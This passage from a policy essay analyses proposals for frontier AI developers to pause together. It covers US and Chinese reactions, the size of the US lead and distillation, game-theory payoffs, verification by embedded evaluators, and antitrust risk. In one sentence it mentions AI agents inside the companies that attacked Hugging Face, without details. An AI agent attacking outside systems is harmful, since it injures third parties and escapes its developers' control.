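### Rejection in Washington and Beijing

The companies cannot count on the government help they asked for. Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax and that neither Nvidia's Jensen Huang nor Meta's Mark Zuckerberg accepted the call to slow down. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement, so a staff member's signature does not reliably show what the company will do.

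Chinese developers showed as little interest. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that they released 16 models in one month after Amodei's appeal, and that a DeepSeek engineer said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes the technology analyst Xiang Ligang, who calls it contradictory for Amodei to ask China to cooperate on pacing while proposing restrictions meant to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

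Xiang has a point, because a country that waits while its rival pulls further ahead would get close to the worst payoff in either table. Amodei could answer that export controls protect the democracies if China refuses to cooperate. But Chinese leaders have little reason to agree to a slowdown unless the United States is willing to give up some of the advantage those controls provide in return.

### The lead over China

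The argument for racing China is strongest when the concern is military power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports that Amodei fears an authoritarian government with the best AI could gain permanent military superiority or repress its people far more deeply. If he is right, losing the lead could itself be irreversible.

How long the United States can wait without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. That estimate is based on public release dates, and the article adds about two months because American companies keep their best models in-house for longer. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best Chinese open-weight model only about three months behind the best public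 closed models on 3 December. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports a performance gap of 2.7% between the two countries' top models, but a small difference in scores can take months to close.

ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than people assume, because Chinese developers gain so much by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models (a practice called distillation), buy the same training materials more cheaply a few months later, and copy proven methods. The Washington think tank IFP estimates that American companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases about half of that lead. If American companies held back finished models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

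Limits on computing power would shorten the American lead over China, but perhaps not eliminate it. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, a rule that halved American companies' computing power would shorten the lead by about three months. That assumes past trends continue and that China does not get many more chips.

Both arguments have limits. Holding back finished models keeps the American lead because the companies go on improving their models in private, so it does little about dangers that arise inside the companies, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Copying may also be getting harder already. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data lost to distillers by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, China will fall further behind even without an American pause. American companies would then have more time to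 spare, but they could no longer assume that pausing releases would slow China down too, because China would already be copying less.

### Whether the leaders want to freeze the market

Critics suspect that leading AI companies want a pause because it would keep rivals behind them. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June offer. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese AI researcher who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that companies gain status and higher valuations by portraying their technology as dangerous.

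The incentive is real, but its effect depends on the rule. A limit on capability stops the leader first and lets followers catch up, so it does little to protect a lead. A ban on new entrants, or an evaluation that costs a small company as much as a large one, would protect the leaders well. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and critics can check whether a bill does so. They can also check whether a company accepts limits on itself before its rivals do. Anthropic's six weeks are some evidence that it does, though an audit would make that evidence stronger.

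### Making it safer to wait

A conditional promise to pause helps only if its condition can be met. Tech Trenches called the June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A single company's refusal would release all the others. Companies could make the condition easier to meet by requiring only their two or three closest rivals to join.

Developers could also pause for two weeks at a time and continue only if the others did. In the assurance table, waiting alone has a payoff of 0, so a developer needs to be 50% sure its rival will wait. If a short pause raises that payoff to 0.9, the developer needs to be only about 9% sure. Short pauses would not be enough in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because racing would still have the higher payoff. But companies compete over one model after another. Suppose each developer waits until the other races, and then races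 forever. With the payoffs in the first table, both do better by waiting as long as each round matters at least a third as much as the round before it. This no longer holds if a company expects one model to win the race outright, which recursive self-improvement makes easier to believe.

All of this requires companies to know when a rival has raced instead of pausing. That is harder to check than missiles, and Anthropic accepts that a company that secretly continues could take the lead. Within the United States, embedded evaluators could do some of the checking. METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to confirm when pretraining starts in January, and telling rivals that date would not reveal how capable the model is. OpenAI's assessors work under narrower terms, and no comparable arrangement covers Chinese developers. American companies could therefore partly verify a pause among themselves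 within months, but a global pause would have to begin with much less assurance that others were complying.

American companies that agree to pause together also risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts normally condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking why they made it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause has that form. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, others stop work on similar models, and all resume once they meet safety thresholds.

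The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. It is low if each decides alone, higher if each signs a contract with the same auditor, and highest if they sign a formal agreement with each other. The notices, checks and penalties that would enforce a pause are also the evidence a court would use to find an unlawful agreement. Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help, since the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Companies that lost could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

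The limits that Altman and Brockman propose could conflict with antitrust law unless the government backed them. Felstead suggests that federal agencies publish guidance on which safety agreements they would accept, but he opposes a general exemption because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. That caution is sensible in an industry with so few leading companies. An exemption also wouldn't give any company a reason to cooperate.

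A law requiring the pause would let companies wait together without conspiring, and its penalties would change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a fine worth more than 1 makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for government power over dangerous models in June. The US government has already made companies wait, with few formal rules in place. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. An American law would still leave China free to continue, but on ChinaTalk's estimates the United States could tolerate a moderate slowdown without an agreement.

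Until such a law exists, companies can limit their refusals to particular steps. OpenAI gave up one model and went on selling others, and Anthropic postponed one training run while its smaller experiments continued. A narrow refusal sets a company back less than a broad one, so the company is more likely to make it when competitors are close. It works when the danger comes from the particular step being withheld. If the danger comes from the overall pace of research, a company that delays only one run may reach the same point just a few weeks later.
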